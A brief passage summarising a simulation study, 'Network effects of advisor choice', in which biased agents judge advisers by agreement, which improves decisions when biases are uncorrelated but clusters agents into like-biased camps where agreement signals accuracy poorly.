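*Network effects of advisor choice* describes a simulation that gives some support to the commenters' case for discounting. Each agent had a fixed bias, and agents who never learned the right answers judged advisers by how often the advisers agreed with them. This improved the agents' decisions as long as biases were uncorrelated, because an agent and an adviser with unrelated biases are likely to agree mainly when both are right. But trust also sorted the agents into camps with the same bias, and agreement within such a camp is a much poorer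 sign of accuracy.
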